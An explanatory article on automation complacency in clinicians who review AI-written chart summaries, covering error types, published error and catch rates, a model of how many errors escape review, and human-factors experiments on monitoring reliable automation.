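# Automation complacency as AI clinical summarizers become more accurate

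## AI chart summaries and how clinicians check them

An AI chart summary is a short text in which a language model condenses a patient's medical record for a particular use, such as a hospital discharge or a handoff between teams. Hospitals rely on a clinician to read the draft, correct it and take responsibility for it. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its failures warrant, and so missing some of them. As chart summaries improve, clinicians may check them less well and catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. How much this matters depends on which errors the drafts contain, how common they are, and how much work it takes to find one.

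### Where the summaries appear

The hospital course section of a discharge summary describes what happened during a stay, and the patient's family doctor may have little other information about it. A handoff note accompanies a patient who moves from the emergency department to a ward. A pre-visit summary prepares a clinician for an appointment. Emergency physicians open their notes with a "one-liner", a single sentence that gives the patient's age, relevant history and reason for coming.

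AI chart summaries are attractive because they save time. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), family doctors read simulated records of just ten consultations each. Their median reading time was 7 minutes, while a standard appointment in British general practice lasts 10 minutes. The language model GPT-4 produced its summaries in a median of 16 seconds.

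US hospitals have adopted these tools quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 34% used AI to generate discharge summaries, 33% to summarize charts for nursing handoffs and 26% to summarize them for transitions of care. They estimated that 77% used generative AI of any kind. The 2024 survey asked only about generative AI built into the electronic health record, so the fairest comparison between the two years is limited to those tools. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, reported that 31.5% of hospitals used them in 2024. The figure rose to 61% in 2025.

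In February 2026 Epic, which makes the most widely used hospital record system in the United States, said that clinicians were using its pre-visit summary feature more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. By August its chief executive was telling customers that over 300 healthcare organizations used its summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

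### How a model writes the draft, and what the signer does

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes Epic's hospital-course tool as a Dutch university hospital ran it. The software collects the patient's demographics, problem list, coded events and certain types of note, and puts them in date order. It then sends them to the model (here OpenAI's GPT-4o) with fixed instructions to favor clinically relevant information, leave out routine detail and infer nothing beyond the notes. Laboratory results, vital signs and imaging findings reach the model only if somebody mentioned them in a note.

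Other systems select material from the chart before they write, so a fact can be left out before the writing starts. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for writing one-liners, or one-sentence patient summaries. The model first chose which types of note mattered for the patient's complaint, then wrote the sentence from those notes, guided by three physician-written examples from similar cases. On average it used a little over half of the available notes. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an older handoff tool that used simple rules to copy test results and medications, while one model picked out the important sentences and a second turned them into a narrative.

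The clinician then sees the draft as editable text inside the record. The Dutch hospital requires its clinicians to review and edit it. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a January 2026 study of ten physicians using such summaries, also makes the physician responsible for verification. But review can mean reading the draft through to see whether it makes sense, which might take a minute, or comparing it with the chart, which brings back much of the reading that the summary was supposed to save.

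### Three kinds of error

How a clinician checks a summary matters because only some errors can be noticed by reading the summary alone. Errors are usually classified into three types, which Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) define in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. An inaccuracy contradicts correct information in the chart. A fabrication, which many papers call a hallucination, is a statement that nothing in the chart supports. An omission is an important fact in the chart that the summary leaves out.

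Take an invented patient, a 71-year-old woman with pneumonia, whose chart contains these entries:

- Day 1: Cough and fever. Takes metoprolol, a heart drug, 50 mg twice a day.
- Day 2: CT scan shows pneumonia in the right lung and a 9 mm nodule in the left. Radiologist advises a repeat scan in three months.
- Day 3: Slow heart rate. Metoprolol down to 25 mg twice a day.
- Day 5: Fever gone. Home with three more days of antibiotics.

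The model drafts this:

> A 71-year-old woman with right-sided pneumonia responded well to antibiotics. The team reduced her metoprolol for a slow heart rate, from 25 mg to 50 mg twice a day. She went home on day 5 with three more days of antibiotics and has an appointment at the lung clinic in two weeks.

The draft reverses the metoprolol doses, which is an inaccuracy. An attentive reader can notice this from the summary alone, because going from 25 to 50 is not a reduction, but would still need the chart to learn which dose is right. Many inaccuracies have no such clue. If the draft had said the dose was unchanged at 50 mg, it would have seemed plausible. A real summary in the January 2026 study also read plausibly, but it described a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) as "severe" where the notes had "moderate". That paper classifies the mistake as a hallucination, while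 the definitions above make it an inaccuracy. Such differences in classification are one reason to be careful when comparing published rates.

The lung clinic appointment is made up. A reader would expect one after pneumonia, so they can only catch the error by checking the chart, but at least they have a specific statement to look up. Williams and colleagues found 11 such invented specialist follow-ups in GPT-4's summaries.

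The draft's omission of the nodule is the most dangerous of the three errors because the nodule could be an early cancer. Nothing in the draft hints at it, so a reviewer would have to read the chart more or less as if the summary did not exist, or already know about the scan. A doctor who looked after the woman all week may well remember the scan, but one meeting her for the first time with only a pre-visit summary would not know about it.

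### Error rate, catch rate and escaped errors

Three quantities describe how drafting and checking work together. The error rate is the share of drafts that contain an error that matters, before anyone reviews them. The catch rate is the share of existing errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. An escaped error is one still in the text after review, and if each faulty draft contains a single error, then

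escape rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate).

If 200 of 1,000 drafts contain an error and the reviewer catches 60% of them, the reviewer corrects 120 and misses 80, which leaves errors in 8% of the drafts. If a better model then lowers the error rate from 20% to 5% and the reviewer still catches 60%, the reviewer corrects 30 errors and misses 20. Corrections fall by three quarters even though the reviewer is checking just as well. A hospital therefore can't conclude from fewer edits that its clinicians are checking less well, or from fewer missed errors that they are checking well.

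Epic's feature is used 16 million times a month, so if even one use in a thousand left a clinician with an uncorrected error, there would be 16,000 such errors a month.

### How common the errors are

Nearly all the published figures are error rates for drafts that no clinician had corrected, so they don't measure how often clinicians catch the errors. Pilots at Stanford and NYU Langone are among the exceptions.

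Williams and colleagues gave 100 emergency department notes to both GPT-3.5 and its successor, GPT-4. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary against the original note, and the researchers counted how many summaries contained each type of error.

| Share of summaries with | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| an inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| a fabrication | 64% | 42% |
| an omission | 50% | 47% |
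| no error of any type | 10% | 33% |

Both models are now outdated, and the fabrication figures were probably too high even then. In 15 of GPT-4's 48 fabrications, the model had filled in words that the researchers' database had blanked out for privacy, which would not happen with a live record. Most errors were also minor. A senior physician rated their potential for harm at 0.57 on average, on a scale from 0 to 7. Inaccuracies fell by more than two thirds from one model to the next, but omissions barely changed.

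By 2026, model-written summaries were matching or beating physicians' own in some blinded comparisons. Golchini and colleagues showed emergency physicians 99 pairs of one-liner summaries, one by GPT-4o and one by the physician who had treated the patient. On a five-point scale, the raters gave the model 4.18 for accuracy and the physicians 3.40. They also rated the model higher for completeness and usefulness, and preferred its version in 50.5% of cases and the physician's in 38.4%. Raters could consult the same notes that the model had received. This may have favored the model, because a physician's summary could include true details learned at the bedside that raters could not confirm from the notes.

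The gap between what physicians know and what the chart contains can be very large. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), only 18.8% of 33,522 facts in physician-written discharge summaries had identifiable support in the earlier record. The rest may have come from talking to the patient, decisions on the day of discharge, or the physician's own synthesis. If a model's draft lacks such a fact, the model may have left it out or may never have had the information.

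The Dutch comparison was larger, and its results were closer. Pairs of clinicians, drawn from a pool of eight, rated 292 physician-written discharge summaries and their GPT-4o counterparts for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both. The model's versions were less complete and more concise, and both raters trusted them in 85.3% of cases, against 95.5% for the physicians' versions. Mehri and colleagues also report that the raters identified no fabrications. I put little weight on that because the raters did not have the chart. They could have noticed an implausible statement, but they would have missed the lung clinic appointment in the example above.

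Physicians still do better in some of these comparisons. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a June 2026 study of ward-round records for poisoning patients, found that physicians made 1.38 errors per record and the newer GPT-5.1 made 2.31. Omissions accounted for most of the difference, and fabrication rates did not differ significantly. In *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*, which covered 20 pediatric orthopedic cases, blinded raters also scored the human summaries higher, at 5.2 against 4.5. Models seem to have reached rough parity with physicians on some summarizing tasks, and which does better seems to depend a good deal on the specialty and on what the raters could see.

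These numbers can't be converted into one another because they measure different things: the share of summaries with an error, the mean number of errors per record, and a five-point rating. Some studies count errors by the sentence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites work by Asgari and colleagues, who found fabrications in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. That rate is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 42%, which is a share of summaries. If errors fell independently, a 20-sentence note would contain at least one fabrication about a quarter of the time at the 1.47% rate.

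Discharge summaries written by doctors also contain errors. Legault, Ostro and colleagues (2012), in *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents*, checked 90 summaries against the patients' charts. The medication list was inaccurate in 35.7% of the summaries that included one. Follow-up instructions were inaccurate in 17.9%, and the account of the hospital course in 13.3%. The writers were in their first two months of residency, so experienced physicians would presumably do better. But residents write most discharge summaries in teaching hospitals, and a model's draft often replaces text of this kind.

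Drafts from recent models now rarely contain fabrications, but omissions are still common. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial patient records, found fabrication rates close to zero for every model tested. Even with the best prompting method, the same models left out 45% to 62% of the relevant findings when summarizing a patient's whole record. These omission rates depend heavily on which findings the benchmark counts as relevant, since any summary has to leave things out.

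Clinicians' own judgments are stronger evidence that AI summaries leave out important information. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a pilot with 62 breast surgery patients in which 84% of AI summaries scored well for accuracy, but 45% got a negative score for leaving out pertinent information. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions that a detection program had flagged in 25 AI-written hospital courses. Both confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25, but they often disagreed about individual items. Of 250 candidates, at least one clinician accepted 141 and both accepted only 71, so the measured omission rate depends partly on who is judging.

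## The argument that more accurate summaries get weaker checking

The idea that people supervise a machine less well as it becomes more reliable is decades older than language models. Its classic statement comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, who wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Clinical writers have since applied the idea to doctors who review AI output. The idea supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw, because fewer errors can reach the record even when clinicians catch a smaller share of them.

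### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider the human operator unreliable, but their own design errors can be a major source of operating problems. They also leave the operator with whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that may come with little support.

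One of those tasks is to take over when the automatic system fails. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent years watching the system may be inexperienced again. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily remember what they use often. Someone who has not been running the process also lacks a current picture of it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A doctor who has read only a patient's summary similarly lacks a current picture of the patient.

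The other task is monitoring, which Bainbridge argued people do badly because they can't keep their attention on something that almost never goes wrong. She cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 for the claim that even a highly motivated person can stay attentive for only about half an hour when little is happening. Operators also stop monitoring effectively once the system has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers sometimes made them keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

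Bainbridge thought it a more serious problem that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. She called this check "an impossible task". The computer takes more factors into account than a person can follow, and works too fast, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgment was too poor to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to overrule them.

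Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the fault is too large to correct. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" for this reason. *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch's 2017 tribute that reuses her title, describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine on its way to San Francisco. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections, reached its limit, and disengaged. The aircraft went into a steep spiral dive and came within seconds of hitting the sea before the crew recovered. Investigators faulted the captain for failing to monitor the instruments properly.

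Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

Only part of this applies to chart summaries. A clinician reads a finished text instead of watching dials for hours, and can stop to compare it with the chart, so checking is slow but possible. But a clinician who only reads the draft is, much like Bainbridge's operator, judging whether the output looks acceptable. The evidence is also limited. Bainbridge argued from other people's studies, and Strauch chose accidents, where something had already gone wrong. Neither reports how often monitoring fails.

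### The argument applied to clinicians

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) gives an early clinical version of this argument. It says that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several other tasks, and when they are at the end of a shift. A doctor who signs discharge summaries at the end of a busy day meets all of these conditions.

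Biro and Salvador (2025) make the argument most directly in *Understanding the AI Wave*, an issue brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which does not necessarily share their views. They describe clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing a machine's output, which makes the clinician "the final filter". If a model rarely makes errors, clinicians may become less vigilant over time and miss the few it does make.

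Biro and Salvador call this effect vigilance decrement, but that term usually means a decline in detection during a single period of monitoring. The effect they describe is closer to automation complacency. The AHRQ brief cites two 1990s studies of human monitoring for this step, neither about clinicians, so its claim about hospitals is a hypothesis based on findings from other settings.

The brief also mentions the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it. Clinicians who let software write their notes may therefore remember less about their patients. This would make omissions, such as the missing lung nodule in the pneumonia example, even harder to notice.

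The argument can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. As models improve, errors in the drafts become rarer.
2. Clinicians learn that the drafts are usually right, and look less carefully.
3. When clinicians do look, they miss a larger share of the errors because the errors are rare.
4. The errors that remain are no easier to see than the earlier ones.
5. So the catch rate falls.

Premises 2 and 3 describe separate mechanisms, and either alone could lower the catch rate. Reduced effort depends partly on incentives. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. But if people miss rare things even when they are trying, paying them to try harder will only partly help.

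The fourth premise is necessary because reviewers could still catch a high proportion of errors if the remaining ones were obvious. There is little reason to expect that they will be. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026) points out that these tools produce fluent text whether or not it is correct. An invented follow-up appointment looks the same in a good model's draft as in a bad model's.

The first premise holds better for fabrications, which have become rare in recent models, than for omissions, which have not. The argument therefore currently applies best to fabrications and inaccuracies. However, clinicians judge a tool by the errors they notice. If most omissions go unnoticed, a tool that often leaves things out can still seem reliable, and the second premise could then apply to omissions as well.

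A reviewer's catch rate can also fall when they check just as carefully as before. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. In a batch of drafts with 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, they catch 62 of the 100. If a better model removes 50 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, they catch 17 of the remaining 50, and their catch rate drops from 62% to 34%. Something like this may already be happening, since moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 removed most inaccuracies but hardly any omissions. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't prove complacency unless the errors before and after are equally hard to find.

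### Three different conclusions

People draw three conclusions from this argument, and the evidence they need is different for each.

The weakest claim is that clinicians catch fewer errors when drafts contain fewer errors. This is nearly always true, even if the checking is as good as before, because there are fewer errors to catch.

The argument is that clinicians catch a smaller share of the errors as summaries become more accurate. Testing this requires knowing how many errors the summaries contained, which hospitals usually don't know.

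In its strongest form, the argument is that a more accurate summarizer lets more errors into the record and so makes patients less safe. A falling catch rate alone does not establish this. Outside medicine, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model of a similar claim, in which people make less effort as the AI improves, so users may do worse with a high-performing algorithm than with a lower-performing one. The author tested the model in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. The result might not carry over to clinical summaries, because recruiters add their own judgment of a candidate to the algorithm's, while a clinician who reviews a summary mostly removes errors from it.

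### When a better model would let more errors through

The earlier formula for the escape rate needs one change, because the catch rate may depend on how common errors are. With E for the escape rate, e for the error rate and d(e) for the catch rate, it becomes

E = e(1 − d(e)).

The change in the escape rate as the error rate changes is the derivative

dE/de = 1 − d(e) − e·d′(e),

where d′(e) is the slope of the catch rate. A better model lowers e. It therefore lets more errors through only where this derivative is negative, that is, where

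e·d′(e) > 1 − d(e).

The left-hand side measures how fast the catch rate falls for a given proportional fall in errors, and the right-hand side is the share of errors that the reviewer misses. If a reviewer catches 70% of errors and misses 30%, and errors become 1% rarer, the catch rate has to fall by more than about 0.3 percentage points before more errors escape. For a reviewer who catches 95%, the threshold is about 0.05 points. Escapes are most likely to rise where the checking used to be very good.

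For large improvements there is a simple limit. Suppose that errors fall k-fold, and that the catch rate goes from d₀ to d₁. Escapes rise only if

1 − d₁ > k(1 − d₀).

The left-hand side is at most 1, when the reviewer catches nothing, so escapes can rise only if the old catch rate was above 1 − 1/k. That threshold is 50% if errors halve, 75% if they fall fourfold, and 90% if they fall tenfold. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, a better model cut the error rate from 20% to 5%, and the reviewer had been catching 60% of errors. Even if that reviewer had stopped checking altogether, escapes would have fallen from 80 to 50.

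The next table applies this to 10,000 summaries, using only illustrative inputs. The share of drafts with errors falls from 10% to 1%, and by the end the reviewer catches only 40% of the errors.

| | Errors | Catch rate | Caught | Escaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model, good reviewer | 1,000 | 70% | 700 | 300 |
| Old model, excellent reviewer | 1,000 | 95% | 950 | 50 |
| New model, either reviewer | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |

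For the good reviewer, escapes fall from 300 to 60 even though the catch rate drops by 30 percentage points. For the excellent reviewer, they rise from 50 to 60. The hospital would find this rise hard to notice because it sees only corrections, which fall from 950 to 40. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on institutions that review large volumes of AI output, Naito (2026) likewise argues that institutions observe and respond to only the errors that reviewers detect.

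The 10% starting point is plausible. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians who commented on 147 real summaries noted 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. An audit of 50 drafts in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found 6 omissions and one fabrication, an account of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Many of those omissions were probably minor, since physicians who wrote the notes by hand left out the same items more than half the time. Five of the six physicians who reviewed the draft with the fabrication removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This 83% catch rate is based on a single error.

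The catch rate might also fall gradually. Laboratory work on rare targets suggests that detection falls by roughly the same number of points each time the targets become ten times rarer. Suppose that each tenfold fall in errors costs 30 points of catch rate. Then

d(e) = a + 0.30 log₁₀ e,

where a is a constant, and e·d′(e) is 0.30 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 0.13. Escapes then rise only while the reviewer misses less than 13% of errors, which means while the catch rate is above about 87%.

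The excellent reviewer starts above 87%. As the error rate falls from 10%, this reviewer's escapes rise from 50 to a peak of about 70 at an error rate of 5.4%, then fall to 35 at 1%. The good reviewer starts below 87%, so escapes fall from the beginning. On these assumptions, a better model increases escapes only temporarily, and only where the checking was excellent to begin with.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the same escape formula to a reviewer who knows the true error rate and weighs the time spent checking against the harm of a missed error. Under Lijo's assumptions, this case falls exactly on the boundary, so the number of escapes stays the same as the model improves, until checking is no longer worth the time.

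The published catch rates are far below 87%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If a reviewer catches a third of errors and the model's error rate then falls more than 1.5-fold, fewer errors will get through even if the reviewer stops catching any. Chart summaries differ from messages to patients, and a doctor who knows the patient may catch more. But if catch rates for summaries are close to these, the strongest conclusion is wrong for most hospitals.

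### The case for better drafts

Opponents of the argument can accept all its premises and still prefer the more accurate model, because it leaves fewer errors for reviewers to miss. If 10,000 drafts contain 100 errors, at most 100 can go uncaught, however little anyone checks. A hospital that kept a less accurate model to keep its clinicians alert would be sure to get more errors in its drafts but might not get more careful checking. Clinicians who spend less time checking could also give some of that time to patients.

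Aviation is the obvious precedent, since airliners have become far more automated and far safer. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports that the number of accidents has fallen each decade, while flights by commercial jets rose from 1.8 million in 1965 to 35.2 million in 2025. The newest generation of jets, in which software stops the pilot from flying outside safe limits, has had about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights over ten years, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the previous generation. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that fatal accidents from loss of control in flight are 90% lower in the newest generation.

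Airbus makes these aircraft, so it has an interest in the comparison. Its figures also leave out the crash of a Boeing 787 in June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including that crash would not close the gap between the generations.

A bigger difficulty is that automation was only part of what changed in aviation. Airbus' *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°* also credits regulation, training and safety culture. Some of the new technology was a form of checking, such as the system that warns a crew when the aircraft is getting too close to the ground. According to the AHRQ brief, the move from flying to monitoring at first led to missed warnings, over-trust and a loss of manual skill, which the industry later reduced through research, redesign and training. So aviation is good evidence that complacency need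 not cancel out the gains from automation, but weaker evidence about a hospital that installs a better model without changing how it checks summaries.

### Volume and harm

Proponents of the argument can reply that total harm is what matters to patients, not the escape rate. Total harm is the number of summaries, times the escape rate, times the average harm from an escaped error. A better model could lower the escape rate and still increase the number of summaries or the average harm.

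Volume could rise because people use good tools more. Naito gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because developers use AI. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but the number of harmful approvals still rises by half. Naito limits this argument to settings where anyone can submit as much as they like, and excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, whose caseload the institution controls.

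Chart summaries are somewhere in between. The number of patients is roughly fixed, but the number of summaries per patient can grow, and use of Epic's pre-visit feature nearly tripled in three months. An error in an additional summary does not always add to the total number of errors, because the summary may replace one that a tired resident would have written, or a chart that nobody would have had time to read.

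Harm per escaped error is the more worrying of the two. Outpatient clinicians spend nearly 80 minutes a day reviewing charts, according to an estimate in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*. Summaries are supposed to cut that time, but reading the chart gives clinicians a second chance to catch a summary's errors. Suppose the discharge summary for the woman with pneumonia leaves out her lung nodule. If her family doctor or the lung clinic opens the scan report for some other reason, the omission may do no harm. If they all rely on summaries, it could delay a cancer diagnosis by a year.

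Lighter checking might also let through worse errors. *Queue & AI* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI in workflows, suggests that longer review may catch the most severe errors first in some settings. If so, a reviewer who spends less time checking would miss more of these errors, and the errors that escaped would do more harm on average. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* raises the related concern that no safeguard remains if physicians stop reasoning about the case themselves.

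These are arguments rather than measurements, but the formula shows how much more harmful the average escaped error would have to become for total harm to rise. For the good reviewer in the table, escapes fall from 300 to 60, so the average escaped error would have to become more than five times as harmful. For a reviewer who started at 90%, escapes fall from 100 to 60, so the harm per escaped error would have to increase by more than two thirds.

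## Automation complacency: less attention to a machine that rarely fails

The argument's second premise is that clinicians check drafts less carefully once they learn that the drafts are usually right. Psychologists have tested a similar claim since the late 1980s, mostly by asking volunteers to watch simulated aircraft instruments or radar screens for problems that a computer had missed. The experiments clearly show that people can stop watching a machine that mostly works, but the evidence that they watch it less as it becomes more reliable is less clear. The effect also seems to depend on having other work to do at the same time.

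### What the term covers

Complacency ordinarily means a state of mind, and it first had that meaning in aviation safety too. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes the definition NASA used to classify aircraft incidents, which begins "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance".

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and defined complacency by three features of behavior. A person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard or optimum requires, and as a result misses a failure or reacts to it very late. A clinician who skims a draft that happens to be correct does not fully meet this definition, because there was no error to miss. Nor does a clinician who checked as much as anyone reasonably could and still missed an error.

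Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. It can lead to a commission error, in which a person follows a machine's wrong recommendation, or an omission error, in which a person fails to act because the machine did not alert them. An omission in a chart summary is the model's mistake, but it can cause an omission error by the reader. In the earlier example of the woman with pneumonia, the draft leaves out a lung nodule, so her family doctor makes an omission error and never orders the repeat scan. It would be a commission error if the doctor left her follow-up to the lung clinic because the draft mentioned an appointment that nobody made.

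Complacency concerns how often people check a machine's work, while automation bias concerns how they use its answer. The two overlap a good deal, and Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention is central to both. A clinician who signs a wrong draft without opening the chart shows both. The best clinical evidence on automation bias comes from mammography, where software marks suspicious spots for a radiologist.

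Complacency also differs from trust, which is an attitude. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) point out that a heavy workload can draw people's attention away from a machine even when they distrust it. They surveyed 475 people online about how often they would check various automated systems in imagined busy situations. People's attitudes to monitoring predicted their answers even after the researchers controlled for their general tendency to trust machines. This is weak evidence about behavior, since nobody had to monitor anything. Complacency is also different from laziness. In the best-known experiment, people missed faults while working hard on two other tasks.

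### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments in which a total of 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, each person had three tasks at once: using a joystick to keep a moving target in the center of a window, switching pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watching four gauges for faults. Software did most of the gauge monitoring.

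The 1992 report describes what appears to be the same main experiment, with 24 adults. In every ten-minute block, a pointer on one of the gauges drifted from its normal position 16 times. When the software detected the fault, a red light came on and the software fixed it within four seconds. When the software missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to see the fault and press a key before it cleared on its own.

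For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It detected either 14 of the 16 faults in every block (88%) or 9 of the 16 (56%, though Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives 52%). For the other group, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the target and the fuel because software was monitoring the gauges. They also said that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch any faults it missed.

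People whose software had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose software had variable reliability. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. Both groups had detected most faults during practice, when they watched the gauges without help. The experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes of the final session. The constant group then improved, but still detected fewer faults than the variable group.

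In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They detected nearly every failure, however reliable the software was. So people could see the faults, but they missed them when other tasks competed for their attention.

Parasuraman and colleagues had used the psychologist Ellen Langer's work to predict the difference between constant and variable reliability. Langer argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that the view hardens if the device behaves consistently. They are less likely to settle on a fixed view of software that keeps changing. Some researchers have since proposed variable reliability as a remedy for complacency, but a hospital could not reasonably make its summaries worse on purpose.

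### Whether higher reliability makes monitoring worse

The 1993 experiment showed that constant reliability produces complacency, though later papers often cite it as evidence that high reliability does. Within the constant-reliability group, the 1992 report found no significant difference between people whose software caught 88% of faults and people whose software caught 56%, a result it described as somewhat surprising. If the groups were of equal size, there were only six people at each level, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Still, it doesn't support the claim that higher reliability produces more complacency, which is the claim that matters most for chart summaries.

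If people detected 33% of failures at both reliability levels, they missed one or two every ten minutes with the more reliable software and between four and five with the less reliable software.

Other experiments did find an effect of reliability. In 1993, May and colleagues found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even when it was quite unreliable, though, they detected fewer than people who did the whole task by hand. Bagheri and Jamieson found in 2004 that people monitored the automation less well when its reliability was high. Merritt and colleagues add that the effect is stronger when people haven't been told why the automation behaves as it does.

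All these systems failed far more often than a real autopilot. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman therefore tested people with automation that failed only once, and found that people who had other tasks often missed the failure, especially late in a session. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while they monitored several displays. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. Performance got worse as people gained experience with the system, and was worst when the displays were hard to interpret. Bailey's 2004 doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, describes two studies so similar that they are probably the same ones, so the two works should count as one piece of evidence.

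One careful experiment found almost no complacency. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, asked 40 students to watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen showed 16 aircraft, and the students had to notice conflicts, when two aircraft on the same flight path were at the same altitude. Half the students had a computer aid that announced conflicts. It missed two, one in the first half hour and one near the end.

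The 20 students with the aid had 40 chances in total to catch a conflict it had missed, and they caught 35. The students without the aid caught 36 of the same 40. The aid slowed students down the first time it failed: they took an average of 28 seconds to see the conflict, compared with 14 seconds for students without it. By the second failure, the difference was no longer significant. A real difference of 10 or 15 percentage points could go undetected in a study of this size, but a difference as large as the 49 points between the two groups in 1993 is unlikely to.

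Several things could explain the contrast. Thackray and Touchstone's students had no separate manual task, and the 1993 experiment also found excellent detection when the gauges were the only task. The students were told that backing up the computer was an important part of their job, while the 1993 participants were told to concentrate on something else. Thackray and Touchstone suspected that the students took the backup role seriously and worked hard at it. The students also had 90 seconds to notice each conflict, compared with ten seconds for each gauge fault.

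### Looking without noticing

If complacency is a shift of attention, eye movements should show it. In a 2005 study, Metzger and Parasuraman tracked eye movements and found that people who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed what the automation was doing. Bagheri and Jamieson got similar results, as did Wickens and colleagues.

People can miss a fault even when it is in plain view. In 1997, two research teams moved the gauges for the automated task to the center of the screen so that people could not avoid looking at them, but people still missed the failures.

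Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, measured this more precisely, in a setting closer to reviewing a chart summary. Engineering students ran a spacecraft's simulated life support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks. The researchers worked out in advance which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, and recorded which ones each student opened.

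On average, the students opened 60% of the readings they needed. After a dozen correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who rejected it had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had just opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. A hospital that only counted how often its doctors opened the chart before signing would miss this kind of error.

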